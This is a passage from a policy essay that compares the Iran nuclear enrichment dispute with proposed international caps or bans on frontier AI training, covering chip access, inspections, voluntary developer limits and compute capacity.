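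The Iranian case may be more relevant to countries other than the United States and China. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, and members could use sanctions or stronger measures to stop them from developing superintelligence. American and Chinese inspectors would approve every monitored training run, wherever it took place. Other governments could complain, as Iran has, that stronger states were deciding what technology they could have. The draft addresses this mainly by letting members keep and use their chips under supervision. Iran's experience suggests that governments, including those that quarrel with Washington or Beijing, would have to see this access as dependable for decades.

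The civil stakes are also far larger for AI. A year's enrichment for Bushehr would cost about $29 million, and Iran could buy the fuel abroad. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that spending serves customers using existing models, which the draft would still permit. But the strongest economic argument against Iranian enrichment is that Iran could get the same benefit without it. That argument is much weaker against AI development, because no one can import a better model if no one may train it.

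Iran has kept inspectors out of its plants, but it can't edit what the IAEA reports to its board. AI has no established inspectorate, and outside checks depend largely on what companies allow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed independent evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Yet METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

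### Two readings of the Iranian case

Supporters of an AI cap could cite two events from the Iran dispute. In 2005 the E3 refused to accept a small monitored enrichment plant, and they later faced a much larger programme. In 2018 the United States withdrew from a working cap, and within three years Iran was enriching to 60%. On this reading, governments that hold out for a prohibition may end up with no limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. If the United States and China would accept a higher ceiling with inspections, rejecting it in favour of a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could repeat the E3's mistake.

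However, Iran had put an offer in writing, whereas the limits Pachocki proposes would bind only the companies that chose to adopt them. These voluntary limits are closer to Iran's first suspension, which Iran could end at will. The Iranian record is therefore stronger evidence for accepting a cap that governments can inspect than for accepting whatever developers propose.

Supporters of a prohibition can point out that the JCPOA let Iran keep its engineers, its stored machines and some research, which it used after 2019 to expand well beyond its earlier programme. An AI cap would leave developers with a similar base, and they could expand from it faster, because an operator could redirect installed chips to a prohibited training run within hours. AI companies would also keep learning from every permitted model. This reading is the more worrying of the two for AI, because governments might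 have no time to respond.

A total prohibition is not necessarily the only safe option, because the warning an agreement provides depends more on the capacity it leaves in place than on whether it is called a cap or a ban. A ban on superintelligence that left 100,000 chips in one building would have the same weakness as a ban on enrichment that left Iran its centrifuges. The draft addresses capacity directly in a clause that allows the United States and China to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That clause is closer to the JCPOA's limit on centrifuges than the 10²⁴ threshold is, but it is optional and gives no number.
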